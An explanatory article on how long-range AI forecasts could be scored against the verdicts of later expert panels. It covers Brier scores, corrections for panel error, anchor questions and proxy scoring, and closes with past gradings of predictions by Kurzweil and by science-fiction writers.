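# Scoring long-range AI forecasts against the verdicts of later expert panels

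## Why a panel would stand in for the outcome

Scoring forecasts against a later expert panel is a way to grade predictions that no statistic or agreed event will settle. Researchers store a forecast, ask a group of experts years later what happened, and treat the experts' answer as the outcome when scoring the forecast. AI has made the method more attractive because one system can now answer several hundred questions about the future in a day, and some of the questions people most want answered concern the 2040s.

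Suppose that in October 2026 an AI system gives a 30% probability that the answer to "By 2040, will AI have transformed scientific research?" will be yes. The people running the test save the forecast, the exact wording and the date where nobody can alter them. In 2040 they give ten scientists and historians of science a file of evidence on how laboratories work by then, how long a discovery takes, and who or what designs the experiments, and ask for a yes or a no. Six say yes, so the organisers record the majority's answer as 1 and score the forecast by its squared distance from that answer, (0.30 − 1)² = 0.49. Lower scores are better, and a forecast of 50% would have scored 0.25. If two of the six had voted no, the answer would have been 0 and the system's forecast would have scored 0.09.

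A forecast here is a probability that someone assigns to a question before anyone knows the answer. Resolution means deciding what the answer turned out to be. Usually somebody can look it up, as with an election result or the unemployment rate. A recorded outcome is an answer that anyone can read from data or an undisputed event. The 2040 question has no recorded outcome, so resolving it takes judgment.

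### How the score works

The squared gap in the example is the Brier score, which for a yes-or-no question equals (f − o)², where f is the forecast probability and o is 1 for yes and 0 for no. *ForecastBench* (Karger, Chen and colleagues, 2024) uses it to grade language models, the AI systems behind chatbots, on questions about future events. A perfect forecaster averages 0, and one who always says 50% gets 0.25. The benchmark's leaderboard now shows the Brier Index, which is easier to read. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, describes it as a scale from 0 to 100%, with 50% for an uninformed guess. *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* (2026), which tests a forecasting system on ForecastBench questions, gives the basic conversion, which subtracts the square root of the average Brier score from 1 and multiplies the result by 100. An average of 0.25 becomes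 50, and 0.49 becomes 30.

The Brier score squares the gap between forecast and answer so that forecasters do best, on average, by reporting what they believe. Scoring rules with this property are called proper. Suppose a system believes the probability is 30%. If it reports f, its expected Brier score is 0.3(1 − f)² + 0.7f², which simplifies to (f − 0.3)² + 0.21. This is smallest when f is 0.3. The expected score is 0.21 for reporting 30%, compared with 0.30 for reporting 0% and 0.25 for reporting 50%. If the penalty were the plain distance between forecast and answer, the expected penalty would be 0.42 for reporting 30% but only 0.30 for reporting 0%, so a system trying to score well would report 0% despite believing 30%. When a panel supplies the answer, the Brier score rewards an honest forecast of the panel's verdict, which matches an honest forecast of the truth only so far as the panel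 is right.

A single score is weak evidence of a forecaster's skill. A 30% forecast followed by a yes isn't necessarily a mistake, since things with a 30% chance happen fairly often. A forecaster is calibrated if about 30% of the questions to which it gave 30% resolve yes, and the same holds at 10%, 60% and so on, so calibration can only be judged over a large collection of forecasts. Suppose two systems forecast events that happen 70% of the time, and one always says 70% while the other always says 60%. The better system's average Brier score is lower by only 0.01 (0.21 against 0.22), and luck on individual questions can easily hide a gap that small. It takes roughly 340 independent questions before the gap reaches two standard errors. This is a problem for a scheme that depends on experts' time, because a panel of ten can spend an afternoon on whether AI transformed science but can't give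 that much time to each of 340 questions.

### Three reasons for a missing outcome

Most forecasting tests don't need a panel because their organisers choose questions that a record will answer. Metaculus, a public forecasting platform, specifies its questions so that everyone understands beforehand which outcomes count. Many important questions can't be settled this way, and whether a panel helps depends on the reason.

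Some questions are hard to score only because their dates are far off, and a later panel does not shorten the wait for these. The ForecastBench round of 26 October 2025 included questions on whether the interest rate on six-month US Treasury bills would have risen by each of eight dates, the last of them 24 October 2035. Nobody will need an expert in 2035, because the rate will be in a Federal Reserve database, and a panel that met in 2026 could only add another forecast.

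Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022) propose a faster method in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, because rigorously resolving the most policy-relevant questions may take decades. Their method, reciprocal scoring, randomly assigns highly accurate forecasters to separate teams and scores each team on how well it predicts the other team's median forecast, which gives feedback in days. They report that forecasts made this way are often as accurate as forecasts of the event itself, at least in the short run, but concede that agreement between the teams doesn't guarantee truth and may reflect shared misconceptions. A later panel can share misconceptions too, but its members have more evidence than the reciprocal teams because they have lived through the years in question.

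Other questions rest on a loose concept, such as whether AI will have "transformed" science by 2040, and a panel is useful for these. There will be plenty of records about science by then, including numbers of papers, robots per laboratory and months from hypothesis to result, but none of them measures transformation. The organisers could ask a tighter question instead, such as whether more than half of all papers report the use of AI, but that could resolve yes in a world where scientists use AI to fix their grammar and nothing else has changed. Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock treat this as a trade-off between rigour and relevance and recommend a mixture of questions, some easy to resolve but of doubtful relevance and others relevant but hard to resolve. A panel lets the organisers keep the relevant question, with some loss of rigour.

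Counterfactual questions are the hardest case. Suppose a country passes an AI safety law in 2027, and the question is how many serious accidents it would have had by 2040 without the law. Nobody can observe that outcome. Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock, writing about policies that nobody carried out, say that claims of this type can never be objectively resolved. A panel in 2040 could compare similar countries, look at trends before and after 2027, and produce a considered estimate for the organisers to score forecasts against. But no later record could show that the panel was right, whereas a panel's reading of a loose concept can at least be checked against facts about laboratories. Averaging the two kinds of question into one score would hide that difference.

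The 2040 question about science is both distant and loosely worded. The panel resolves the ambiguity in the wording, but the forecast still can't be scored for fourteen years.

### What the organisers have to choose

Every such scheme depends on a few decisions, which the organisers should make before anyone forecasts so that forecasters know what they are forecasting.

- Who sits on the panel. Working scientists, historians of science and AI developers may well hold different standards for "transformed", and developers have a stake in the answer.
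- What evidence the members see. A fixed file gives everyone the same basis but lets whoever compiles it tilt the result. Free research avoids that, and then two members may disagree only because they read different things.
- Whether they see the forecasts. A panel that has read "30%", with a fluent argument attached, may drift towards it or recoil from it.
- Whether they answer yes or no, by vote share or by probability.
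- Whether they may answer "cannot be judged". If they may, murky questions drop out and the score describes only the clear ones. If they may not, some members will guess, and the guesses will enter the data looking exactly like judgments.

The form of the panel's answer can change a forecast's score a lot. Six of the ten experts in the earlier example said yes. If the majority decides, the answer is 1 and the 30% forecast scores 0.49. If the organisers use the vote share, the answer is 0.6 and the same forecast scores 0.09. If each expert gives a probability and the average is 0.5, the score is 0.04. The scores differ because each method sets a different target for the same forecast. A system that knows it will be scored against a vote share should predict what fraction of future experts will say yes, which is not the same as the chance that AI has transformed science.

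Experts will also disagree, and the organisers need a measure of how much. Raw agreement flatters a panel when one answer is common. Suppose two judges, working separately, go through the same 100 questions. Each says yes to 80 of them, and they give the same answer on 80. That looks respectable. But two people answering at random at those rates would both say yes 64% of the time (0.8 × 0.8) and both say no 4% of the time (0.2 × 0.2), so chance alone would produce 68% agreement. Kappa is the agreement beyond chance, divided by the most there could be:

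κ = (0.80 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68) = 0.12 / 0.32 = 0.375

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means chance level, so 0.375 is low. The judges often disagree about the rarer answer, no. Each says no to 20 of the 100 questions, but they both say no to only 10, so when one says no, the other agrees only half the time. If each had said yes to 50 questions, the same 80% agreement would give a kappa of 0.6. Even a high kappa doesn't show that the judges are right, since two people from the same department may well make the same mistake.

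### How far ahead AI forecasters are tested

On paper, AI systems already make ten-year forecasts every two weeks on ForecastBench, which the Forecasting Research Institute runs. *How well can large language models predict the future?*, by Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger, describes the version relaunched in October 2025. Each round has 500 yes-or-no questions, 250 from prediction markets and forecasting platforms and 250 that software generates from data series. The data questions resolve 7, 30, 90 and 180 days after the forecast, then after one, three, five and ten years.

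Long-range forecasts on ForecastBench cannot be scored yet because their dates have not arrived. For the rounds of 26 October and 9 November 2025, *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* had answers only at 7, 30 and 90 days when its data closed on 10 April 2026. The benchmark's first round, in July 2024, included superforecasters, people with outstanding records in forecasting tournaments. Its three-year forecasts come due in July 2027 and its ten-year forecasts in 2034. A new system joins the main leaderboard after only 50 days, according to Bastani, Kučinskas and Reynolds in *Put your AI forecaster to the test on ForecastBench*.

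In July 2026 the institute announced, in *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*, that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from the superforecasters' median. It added that the superforecasters had last made predictions in 2024, so the comparison rests on extrapolation, and that it planned a new human round and updated data questions for autumn 2026. The result is real progress on the questions that have resolved, but it is weak evidence about forecasts for 2040. For example, one family of ForecastBench questions asks whether a vaccine for a given disease will exist by each date. None of the 20 in the two 2025 rounds resolved yes over one to three months, so a system that always answered 0% would have scored perfectly, though the same answer could be badly wrong over ten years.

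Other AI forecasting benchmarks have shorter horizons than ForecastBench. *WorldReasoner* (2026) contains 345 resolved questions with a median horizon of 86 days. *Benchmarking Forecasting Agents on Yesterday's Tomorrows* (2026) poses every question as of 1 July 2026 and came out in October, which limits its horizons to about three months. Bot tournaments in Metaculus' *FutureEval* (2026) repeat every four months, with a smaller one every two weeks. Human forecasting also lacks long-range results. In 2022 the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament brought together 169 people to forecast long-term threats to humanity, and its accuracy report, *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, covers the 38 near-term questions that had resolved by mid-2025.

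Researchers have tried to score forecasts without waiting for the outcome. ForecastBench, in its 2024 design, scored an unresolved market question against the previous day's crowd forecast, on the argument that crowds move towards the truth as the date approaches. That argument is reasonable for a question closing next month but much weaker for "Will a human step foot on Mars by 2030?", which was in a September 2025 round. Another shortcut is to give a model questions from the past and ask it to forecast as if it did not know the answers. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025) shows how later information leaks into such tests, and a ten-year version run today would need a model with no knowledge of anything after 2016.

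Simulation avoids leakage, since a simulated world can run forward in minutes. In *ForecastBench-Sim* (2026), forecasts got worse with distance, though unevenly. The average Brier score rose from 0.205 at 30 turns ahead to a peak of 0.287, then fell to 0.264 at 210 turns. Nobody knows how a turn in a simulated world compares with a year in the real one.

A limited search of the past year's preprints found no case of a later panel scoring a set of long-range AI forecasts. Such a case is unlikely because GPT-4 came out in March 2023, and a ten-year forecast from it falls due in 2033. *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (2026), a survey of the field, treats scoring against outcomes as the common standard for every type of system it covers. However, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, a recurring survey, asks human experts some questions that a future panel will settle.

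The closest published work on AI forecasts is *Can Large Language Models Forecast What Researchers Study Next?* (2026), in which language models predict research topics and other language models judge whether the predictions were hits. One of the systems made 3,120 predictions in 624 sets of five. Its hit rate was 0.545 when GPT-4.1-mini judged and 0.296 when Qwen3.5-9B did. Part of that gap may reflect failed runs by the second judge, which can count as zeros, rather than real disagreement about meaning. Still, the system's reported hit rate was nearly twice as high with the first judge as with the second.

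## The mathematics of scoring against a fallible panel

The panel that meets in 2040 will get some questions wrong. If it wrongly answers yes more often than it wrongly answers no, a forecaster can score better by overstating the chance of yes than by reporting it honestly. The size of the effect depends on how often the panel errs in each direction. Organisers who can measure those two error rates can correct for them, though the corrected scores will be noisier.

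### The forecast that scores best

Let p be the true probability that the answer is yes. The panel's hit rate, s, is how often it says yes when the true answer is yes. Its false-alarm rate, f, is how often it says yes when the true answer is no. (In the formula for the Brier score above, f stood for the forecast. From here on the forecast is x.)

Suppose p is 10%, s is 90% and f is 20%. Among 100 questions like this, 10 have the true answer yes and the panel recognises 9 of them. The other 90 have the true answer no, and the panel wrongly says yes to 18. It therefore says yes 27 times, and two thirds of those verdicts are wrong. The general formula for the chance of a yes verdict is

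q = sp + f(1 − p) = f + (s − f)p

The forecaster's score depends on the verdict alone, so the expected Brier score of a forecast x is

q(1 − x)² + (1 − q)x² = (x − q)² + q(1 − q)

The second term is the same for everyone, so forecasters' scores differ only because some forecasts are closer to q than others. The best forecast is therefore q = f + (s − f)p, which is 27% here, although the true probability is 10%.

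A forecaster who says 10% gets an expected score of 0.226 from this panel, and one who says 27% gets 0.197. If someone could score them against the true answers, the first would get 0.090 and the second 0.119, so scoring against the panel reverses their order.

The honest forecaster scores better on most questions but worse on average, so looking at single questions wouldn't reveal the problem. The panel says no 73% of the time, and each time the honest forecaster scores 0.01 against the exaggerator's 0.07 (lower is better). In the other 27% of cases, the honest forecaster scores 0.81 and the exaggerator 0.53. More questions don't correct this, because after about 110 independent questions of this kind, the honest forecaster can expect to trail by two standard errors, which most people would read as good evidence of less skill.

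The exaggerator doesn't need to know the panel's error rates either, because any forecast between 10% and 44% scores better than the honest one against the panel's verdicts. A forecast of 40% scores 0.214 against the panel, although its score against the truth would be 0.180, twice as bad as the honest forecast's.

With these error rates, the panel says yes too often when the true probability is below two thirds and too rarely when it is above. A forecaster who is sure the answer is no should say 20%, and one who is sure it is yes should say 90%. The textbook *Machine Learning for Inverse Problems and Data Assimilation* (2024) makes the more general point that scoring rules usually favour more spread-out forecasts when the data used to check them contain noise. For a yes-or-no question, that means forecasts nearer the middle.

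Panel errors distort the results most when events are rare. If the true probability is 1%, the same panel still says yes 20.7% of the time, and only about one in 23 of its yes verdicts is right. Many of the long-range questions people care about, such as those about catastrophes, concern rare events.

The logarithmic score, another proper rule, is more vulnerable to wrong verdicts than the Brier score because it has no upper limit. It is minus the natural logarithm of the probability the forecaster gave to the recorded answer, so lower scores are better. A forecaster who gave 0.1% to something the panel wrongly says happened would score 6.9, while the Brier score can never exceed 1. An appendix to *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* works through a case in which true probabilities are spread evenly from 0 to 1 and every recorded answer has the same chance of being flipped.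 If that chance is 10%, its formulas give an average score of 0.600 for a perfectly calibrated forecaster and 0.582 for one who keeps every forecast between 17% and 83%. The Brier score also favors hedging when verdicts are unreliable, but one wrong verdict can't dominate the average over a whole set of questions.

A larger panel can solve this problem if its members make their mistakes independently. If five such experts each have the error rates above, their majority verdict has a hit rate of 99% and a false-alarm rate of 6%. The majority then answers yes to 15% of the questions in the example, and the honest forecaster wins again. But if the experts all rely on the same misleading file, or learned the same misconception as students, the majority's false-alarm rate stays near 20% however large the panel is.

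### Taking the panel's errors out of the score

If the organisers know s and f, they can replace the verdict V, which is 1 for yes and 0 for no, with

V* = (V − f) / (s − f)

In the example, a yes becomes 0.8/0.7 = 1.143 and a no becomes −0.2/0.7 = −0.286. Both values fall outside the range from 0 to 1, but on average V* equals the true answer, counting yes as 1 and no as 0. When the true answer is yes, the panel says yes 90% of the time, and the average of V* is 0.9 × 1.143 − 0.1 × 0.286 = 1. When the true answer is no, the panel says yes 20% of the time, and the average is 0.2 × 1.143 − 0.8 × 0.286 = 0.

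Squaring the gap between the forecast x and V* puts forecasters in the right order but adds about 0.31 to everyone's score in this example. To remove this excess, the organisers can first simplify the ordinary Brier score, (x − o)². The true answer o is either 0 or 1, so o² = o and the score equals x² + (1 − 2x)o. Replacing o with V* gives the corrected score, x² + (1 − 2x)V*.

| Forecast | Corrected score if the panel says yes | Corrected score if the panel says no | Expected corrected score |
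|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.924 | −0.219 | 0.090 |
| 27% | 0.599 | −0.059 | 0.119 |

The expected scores equal those the forecasters would get against the truth, so the honest forecaster again does better on average. Individual scores can be negative, unlike squared distances, so anyone publishing them should expect questions about this.

In *Surrogate Scoring Rules* (2022), Liu, Wang and Chen develop this idea for any proper scoring rule and prove that the corrected score equals the true one on average. They first circulated it in 2018, borrowing from research on training machine-learning systems with mislabelled data. *Replication Markets* (2020) describes a project that applied surrogate scoring to forecasts of whether scientific findings would hold up when other researchers repeated the study. Weather forecasters had met the problem earlier, because thermometer and satellite readings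 also contain errors. In their talk *Incorporating measurement error in skill assessment*, Briggs, Pocernich and Ruppert pointed out that most methods of checking forecasts assume, openly or not, that the observation is accurate.

The correction makes the score less precise. Liu and colleagues show that dividing by s − f multiplies the variance of the score by 1/(s − f)², which is 1/0.49, or about 2, in the example. The corrected score's variance is about 4.5 times that of a score against a recorded outcome. The honest forecaster's lead over the exaggerator therefore takes about 220 questions to reach two standard errors with corrected verdicts, compared with about 50 with recorded outcomes. The previous section's comparison between systems that forecast 70% and 60%, which needed roughly 340 questions, would need about 700 with this panel.

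A poor panel makes this much worse. With a hit rate of 60% and a false-alarm rate of 40%, the multiplier is 25. If s equals f, the panel is equally likely to say yes whatever the truth is, so its verdicts contain no information about the truth and the formula divides by zero.

*Forecast score distributions with imperfect observations* (2018) describes a correction that Christopher Ferro proposed in 2017, which works the same way as the one above, and then suggests a method that loses less precision. This method starts from the verdict and works out how likely each true answer is. In the example, the true answer is yes with probability one third after a yes verdict and about 1.4% after a no verdict. The organisers can then average the forecaster's two possible scores using those weights. The 10% forecast would get 0.277 after a yes and 0.021 after a no, which averages to 0.090 as it should,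 with far less scatter and no negative scores. But these weights depend on knowing that the true probability is 10%. For questions about the 2040s nobody knows the base rate, and taking it from the forecasts under test would be circular.

### Anchor questions

All of this assumes that s and f are known. One way to estimate them is to include anchor questions, whose recorded outcomes the organisers know and the panel doesn't. For example, a 2040 panel might judge whether most hospitals in some country had adopted a certain tool by 2035, using the same kind of file it gets for the other questions, while the organisers hold a survey that settles it. If the panel says yes to 18 of the 20 anchor questions whose true answer is yes, and to 4 of the 20 whose true answer is no, the estimates are s = 0.9 and f = 0.2.

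Researchers who use language models to grade other models' answers already make this kind of correction. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) recommends running the AI judge on a set of answers that people have labelled, estimating its two error rates, and using them to correct the raw share of answers it calls correct. In one of the paper's examples, the judge accepts 30% of wrong answers and rejects 10% of right ones, so a model that got everything wrong would score 30%. The correction goes back to a 1978 formula by Rogan and Gladen for estimating how common a disease is from an imperfect test, and *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) writes it out. In the notation used here, it subtracts f from the share of yes verdicts and divides by s − f. For the panel in the earlier example, that gives (0.27 − 0.20)/0.7 = 0.10, the true rate.

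Forty anchor questions are too few, though. A panel whose true false-alarm rate is 20% will say yes to two or fewer of 20 true-no questions about one time in five. If it says yes to exactly two, the organisers will estimate f as 10%. The corrected score then favours a forecast of (0.27 − 0.10)/0.8 = 21%, and the exaggerator beats the honest forecaster again. Adding more scored questions doesn't remove this error, because the same wrong estimate is used for all of them. With 100 true-no questions, the estimate of f has a standard error of 4 points, which makes this mistake much less likely. The organisers also need many true-yes anchor questions to estimate s, and those may be hard to find when the events of interest are rare.

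The more serious problem is that anchor questions have recorded outcomes, unlike the questions the panel is needed to judge. A question that a survey can settle probably has clearer evidence behind it than whether AI "transformed" science, so the panel is likely to do better on the anchors. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) shows how the correction amplifies this mismatch, because dividing by s − f also multiplies any error that the anchors fail to capture. If the panel's false-alarm rate is 20% on the anchors but 30% on the loose questions, it will say yes to 36% of the questions in the example, and the corrected figure will be 23% when the truth is 10%. The correction turns an excess of 9 percentage points in yes verdicts into a 13-point error. With a weaker panel, whose s and f are only 0.2 apart, it would multiply the excess by five.

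Organisers could narrow the gap by choosing loosely worded anchors. For instance, they could ask whether a technology "became common", having fixed a numerical threshold in advance, and give the panel the usual mixed file without the threshold. A panel that only interpreted "common" differently would then count as wrong, but this still seems better than estimating a panel's error rates on questions that nobody could get wrong.

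### Errors that follow the forecast

The correction also assumes that, once the true answer is known, the forecaster's information doesn't help predict whether the panel got it wrong. Liu and colleagues prove that honest forecasting gives the best expected score under this assumption.

AI forecasts could break this assumption without anybody cheating. Suppose the true answer is no on every question in a batch, but the evidence is misleading on a fifth of them, for example because companies announced fully automated laboratories that never worked. The panel wrongly says yes to 60% of the misleading questions and 10% of the rest, so its false-alarm rate averages 20%, as before. System A is misled by the same announcements and forecasts 80% on the misleading questions and 10% on the others. System B forecasts 10% throughout. Against the truth, A scores 0.136 and B scores 0.010. If the organisers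 apply the correction with the average error rates (s = 0.9, f = 0.2), B's expected score is still 0.010, but A's is −0.024, so A ranks ahead of B.

This happens even though the organisers know the average error rates exactly. A makes mistakes on the same questions as the panel, and the correction treats shared mistakes and shared insights alike. The problem is worse if the judges have read the forecasts, but it can arise simply because the system and the judges learned from the same sources.

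Wessel, Spuler and colleagues (2026), in *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models*, deal with this by letting the error rates vary with the forecast. They compared AI weather models with the European weather centre's physics-based ensemble forecasts on extreme heat. Which scored better depended on the record of past temperatures they used. Against the starting conditions of the centre's high-resolution forecasts, the AI models scored better. Against ERA5, a reconstruction of past weather, the two were nearly equal at moderate heat thresholds, and the physical model scored better at the highest ones. They then sorted the forecasts into ten bins by probability, estimated a separate pair of error rates for each bin and each month, and corrected the scores. After the correction, the AI models scored better whichever record they used.

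That is a real case in which an imperfect reference changed a ranking and a correction made the results agree. The researchers had an advantage that a later panel lacks, because they could treat one temperature record as the truth when measuring the errors in the other, and they had a vast number of grid cells to count. A panel's organisers would have to fill each of the ten bins with anchor questions of both kinds, so even ten of each kind per bin would mean 200 anchors.

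The binned version gives the right score on average, but it is no longer proper, because a forecaster can sometimes gain by moving a forecast into a neighbouring bin with more favourable error rates. Wessel and colleagues treat the corrected score only as a diagnostic when s − f falls below 0.05, where the variance multiplier reaches 400.

### Scoring against what a good forecaster would have said

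Ozzie Gooen, who works on forecasting methods, has proposed that calibrated experts estimate, after the event, the probability that a well-informed forecaster would have given beforehand. The organisers would then score each forecast against that probability.

His argument starts from rare outcomes. A forecaster could spend weeks improving an estimate of a rare event, and in nearly every case the work would make no difference to their winnings, because the event doesn't occur and everyone who gave it a low probability scores about the same. If the forecast is scored against an expert's probability instead, the careful work affects the score every time.

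Suppose an event has a true probability of 1%, and one forecaster says 1% while another says 3%. When they are scored against outcomes, it takes about 400 independent questions for the better forecaster's lead to reach two standard errors. It takes only four questions if they are scored against expert probabilities that average 1% but vary by about a percentage point from question to question.

Random variation in the experts' figures does not change how forecasters rank by expected score. If the experts' probability e equals the true probability p on average, the expected score of a forecast x is (x − p)² plus the variance of e, which adds the same amount to every forecaster's score. *On Calibration of Large Language Models* (2026) proves the equivalent result for language models' confidence scores, where the reference is a success rate estimated from a few attempts.

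Experiments with human forecasters also support the idea that scoring forecasts against a probability can work better than scoring them against an outcome. *Psychometric Measurement of Forecasters Using the Wisdom of Crowds* reports a study in which 894 people made forecasts and predicted other people's forecasts. Measures based on the group's judgments identified skill more efficiently than scores against what happened. Those judgments came from other forecasters, much as in the reciprocal scoring of Karger and colleagues, rather than from experts looking back.

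The gain disappears if the experts are biased. *Proper Proxy Scoring Rules* (Witkowski, Atanasov and colleagues, 2017) proves that a squared-distance score against a stand-in probability is proper if and only if the stand-in equals the true probability on average. In the example above, if the experts' figures averaged more than 2%, the 3% forecaster would rank first. That takes a bias of little more than one percentage point, and few experts could guarantee a smaller one.

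Witkowski and colleagues also tested how much accuracy scoring loses when it uses a slightly biased stand-in for the outcome. They used data from the Good Judgment Project, which ran a forecasting tournament for US intelligence agencies, and scored people against the average of everyone's forecasts, pushed away from 50%. With 30 questions per pair of forecasters, they estimate that this method picked the better one 73% of the time, compared with 82% for scoring against outcomes. With four questions or fewer, the stand-in did slightly better than the outcomes, presumably because single outcomes are noisy. This fits Gooen's argument and suggests that his scheme is most attractive when a panel can judge only a few questions.

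Replies to the proposal raised two difficulties. The first is that experts who have trained on probabilities in steps of 1% may be very bad at telling 0.004% from 0.008%. Gooen answered that some such figures can be calculated, as lottery odds can, and that the usual reasons for a surprise (someone misread the question, or something unrelated intervened) might be few enough to count over many forecasts. His critic thought that unforeseen causes dominate at extreme probabilities. The critic is probably right about questions such as whether a new technology will cause a catastrophe by 2040, since there are no past cases to count.

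The second difficulty is that the scheme penalizes a forecaster who is better than the judges. Suppose a system has good grounds for 60%, and the experts think that a well-informed forecaster would have said 10%. The system's squared-error penalty is 0.25 if it reports 60% and zero if it copies the experts. If it were scored against outcomes, and 60% was the right probability, its expected penalty would be 0.24 for reporting 60% and 0.49 for copying the experts. A system that forecasts better than its judges would therefore learn to predict their verdicts, and the people running the test would lose the forecasts they most wanted.

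Judges who know the outcome can have this problem too, because of hindsight bias, the tendency to think a known outcome was more foreseeable than it was. It pulls their stated probability up after a yes and down after a no. If the pull is equally strong in both directions, it adds noise but leaves the average correct. In the extreme case, the judges simply state the outcome, which is ordinary scoring. If the pull occurs mainly after a yes, the average is too high. For example, if the true probability is 30%, and judges move 30% of the way to certainty when the event happened but don't move when it didn't, their average will be 36%.

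The repair suggested in the replies is to score the judges as well, against the final outcome, and to compensate forecasters whom they marked down unfairly. A judge who already knows the outcome can get a perfect score by stating it, so judges would have to give their probabilities from a file that stops before the outcome, and the organisers would have to make sure they hadn't learned it elsewhere. This is possible for anchor questions on obscure subjects but not for counterfactual questions, which never get an outcome, although one respondent singled them out as the best use of the scheme.

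## Old human forecasts graded by later judges

The panel in the previous section had invented error rates. Real judges have occasionally graded forecasts made decades earlier, and their results are some of the best evidence of how a later panel might behave. Most of these judges were volunteers or contractors rather than experts, and they graded human forecasts. But their task was much like the one the 2040 panel would face, since they had to read an old forecast and decide whether it had come true.

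Luke Muehlhauser searched for studies that graded old forecasts for Open Philanthropy, a grantmaking organisation that wanted to know how far it could trust forecasts reaching ten years or more ahead. He found a few, including studies by Albright, by Fye and colleagues, and by Kott and Perconti, but concluded that it was difficult to learn much of value from them. He then commissioned Fye and colleagues to grade a further collection. They treated every forecast as a claim that something would first happen in about a certain year, a method that seems hard to apply to forecasts such as one from 1983 that large corporate farms would *not* account for a significant number of farms by 2000. Muehlhauser advised against drawing major conclusions from the results.

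### Ray Kurzweil's predictions for 2009 and 2019

Some of the most detailed gradings concern Ray Kurzweil, an inventor and writer whose 1999 book *The Age of Spiritual Machines* describes life in 2009 and 2019. For *Assessing Kurzweil* (2013), Stuart Armstrong split the 2009 predictions into 172 statements and recruited volunteers on two online forums to grade them as true, weakly true, cannot decide, weakly false or false. Eighteen people volunteered, and nine of them graded statements. Each received the list in a different random order and went as far down it as they liked, so one person graded all 172 statements and another only ten. Together they made 531 assessments, or about three per statement.

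Armstrong told these judges to decide for themselves what words like "many" and "routinely" meant, by asking how a reader in 1999 would have understood them. He also told them not to give Kurzweil the benefit of the doubt on ambiguous statements, because in hindsight a vague prediction can seem to refer to whatever happened. Trivial predictions counted in full. Armstrong allowed two extra years, so a prediction for 2009 still counted as correct if it came true as late as 2011.

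The judges rated statements true or weakly true in 42% of their assessments, false or weakly false in 46%, and were undecided in about 12%. Statements with more judges therefore count for more. One judge supplied almost a third of the assessments, but Armstrong got nearly the same result when he gave each of the nine judges equal weight.

A second group graded the same predictions through Youtopia, a volunteering website. They graded 171 of the 172 statements and gave second opinions on 33. They marked only 30% true or weakly true and 57% false or weakly false. The volunteers' freedom to choose which statements to grade can't explain the gap by itself, since together they graded nearly all of them. Their instructions lacked a clause telling judges to ignore the predictions before and after the one they were grading, which may have made some difference. It seems at least as likely that the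 group, which apparently had about five members, included some harsh graders.

Kurzweil graded himself far more generously. By his count he got 102 of 108 predictions right, or 127 of 147 on a longer list. He had an obvious interest in the result, but part of the gap may come from how each side split the text into predictions. If the first of four statements fails and the other three depend on it, Armstrong's judges would record four misses where Kurzweil might record one. Splitting the text can also raise a forecaster's score. Kurzweil predicted that intelligent roads would be in use for long-distance travel while local roads would remain conventional. One judge marked the first half false and the second half true, then wondered whether the second half deserved any credit.

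Differences this large between judges would greatly change a forecaster's score. Kurzweil gave no probabilities, but suppose he had assigned 86% to every statement, his own hit rate on the longer list. If undecided grades are left out and weak grades count as full ones, his average Brier score would be 0.12 by his own grading, 0.40 by the forum volunteers' and 0.49 by the Youtopia group's. Lower scores are better, and assigning 50% to every statement would score 0.25, so he would look skilled by his own grading and much worse than chance by the other two.

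Armstrong put out a new call for volunteers to grade the 2019 predictions, *Assessing Kurzweil's 1999 predictions for 2019* (2020). Volunteers graded 105 statements, listed in random order, on the same kind of five-point scale. Thirty-four people returned grades, and 24 of them graded every statement. They made 3,078 assessments. That is about 29 per statement, ten times as many as in the first round.

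Kurzweil's forecasts did badly over the longer horizon. Holden Karnofsky (2022), in *The Track Record of Futurists Seems ... Fine*, reports that 52% of the grades were plain "false", and that false and weakly false grades outnumbered true and weakly true ones by almost three to one. Around 10% were undecided, about the same share as before.

The standard deviation of the grades for a statement measures how much the judges disagreed. If the grades run from 1 for true to 5 for false, it is 0 when all the judges agree and 2 when half say true and half say false. The average across the 105 statements was 0.97, about what you would get if half the judges said "false" and half said "cannot decide". The judges all agreed on only five statements, mostly about virtual reality, and marked all five false. They disagreed most about the statement that computation is everywhere, so a student's not having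 a computer is rarely an issue. Its standard deviation was 1.7, compared with 1.4 for an even spread over all five grades, so many judges must have chosen grades near opposite ends of the scale.

These figures aren't comparable with kappa because they aren't corrected for chance agreement. About half of all the grades were "false", so two judges who graded carelessly would still have agreed fairly often.

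Armstrong also told the volunteers judging in 2020 to grade the state of the world in 2019 and to ignore what might be a passing situation. This mattered for Kurzweil's predictions that most meetings, and most contact between teachers and students, would take place at a distance. One reader pointed out that both predictions were false in 2019 but true in 2020 because of the pandemic. A panel that meets a few years late, or judges a trend during a crisis, would need the same instruction.

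### Asimov, Clarke and Heinlein

Karnofsky, then co-chief executive of Open Philanthropy, wanted evidence about people who hadn't become famous for being right. He asked Arb Research, a consultancy, to grade only the predictions that three science-fiction writers, Isaac Asimov, Arthur C. Clarke and Robert Heinlein, made in their non-fiction. He had a stake in the result because he was arguing that people should take long-range forecasts about AI seriously.

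Arb collected 475 files, about a third of the three men's published non-fiction, and searched them for predictions about technology. Contractors helped to grade the predictions as correct, incorrect, or ambiguous/near miss. Karnofsky's figures cover predictions that looked at least 30 years ahead, although most of the predictions had no clear date. For undated predictions, Arb generally assumed the average horizon of the same author's dated ones, so the graders sometimes marked a writer wrong for missing a deadline he had never set.

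Most of the predictions were Clarke's, with 129 correct, 148 incorrect and 48 ambiguous. Asimov had 23 correct, 29 incorrect and 14 ambiguous, and Heinlein had 19, 41 and 7. Excluding the ambiguous cases, Clarke was right 47% of the time, Asimov 44% and Heinlein 32%.

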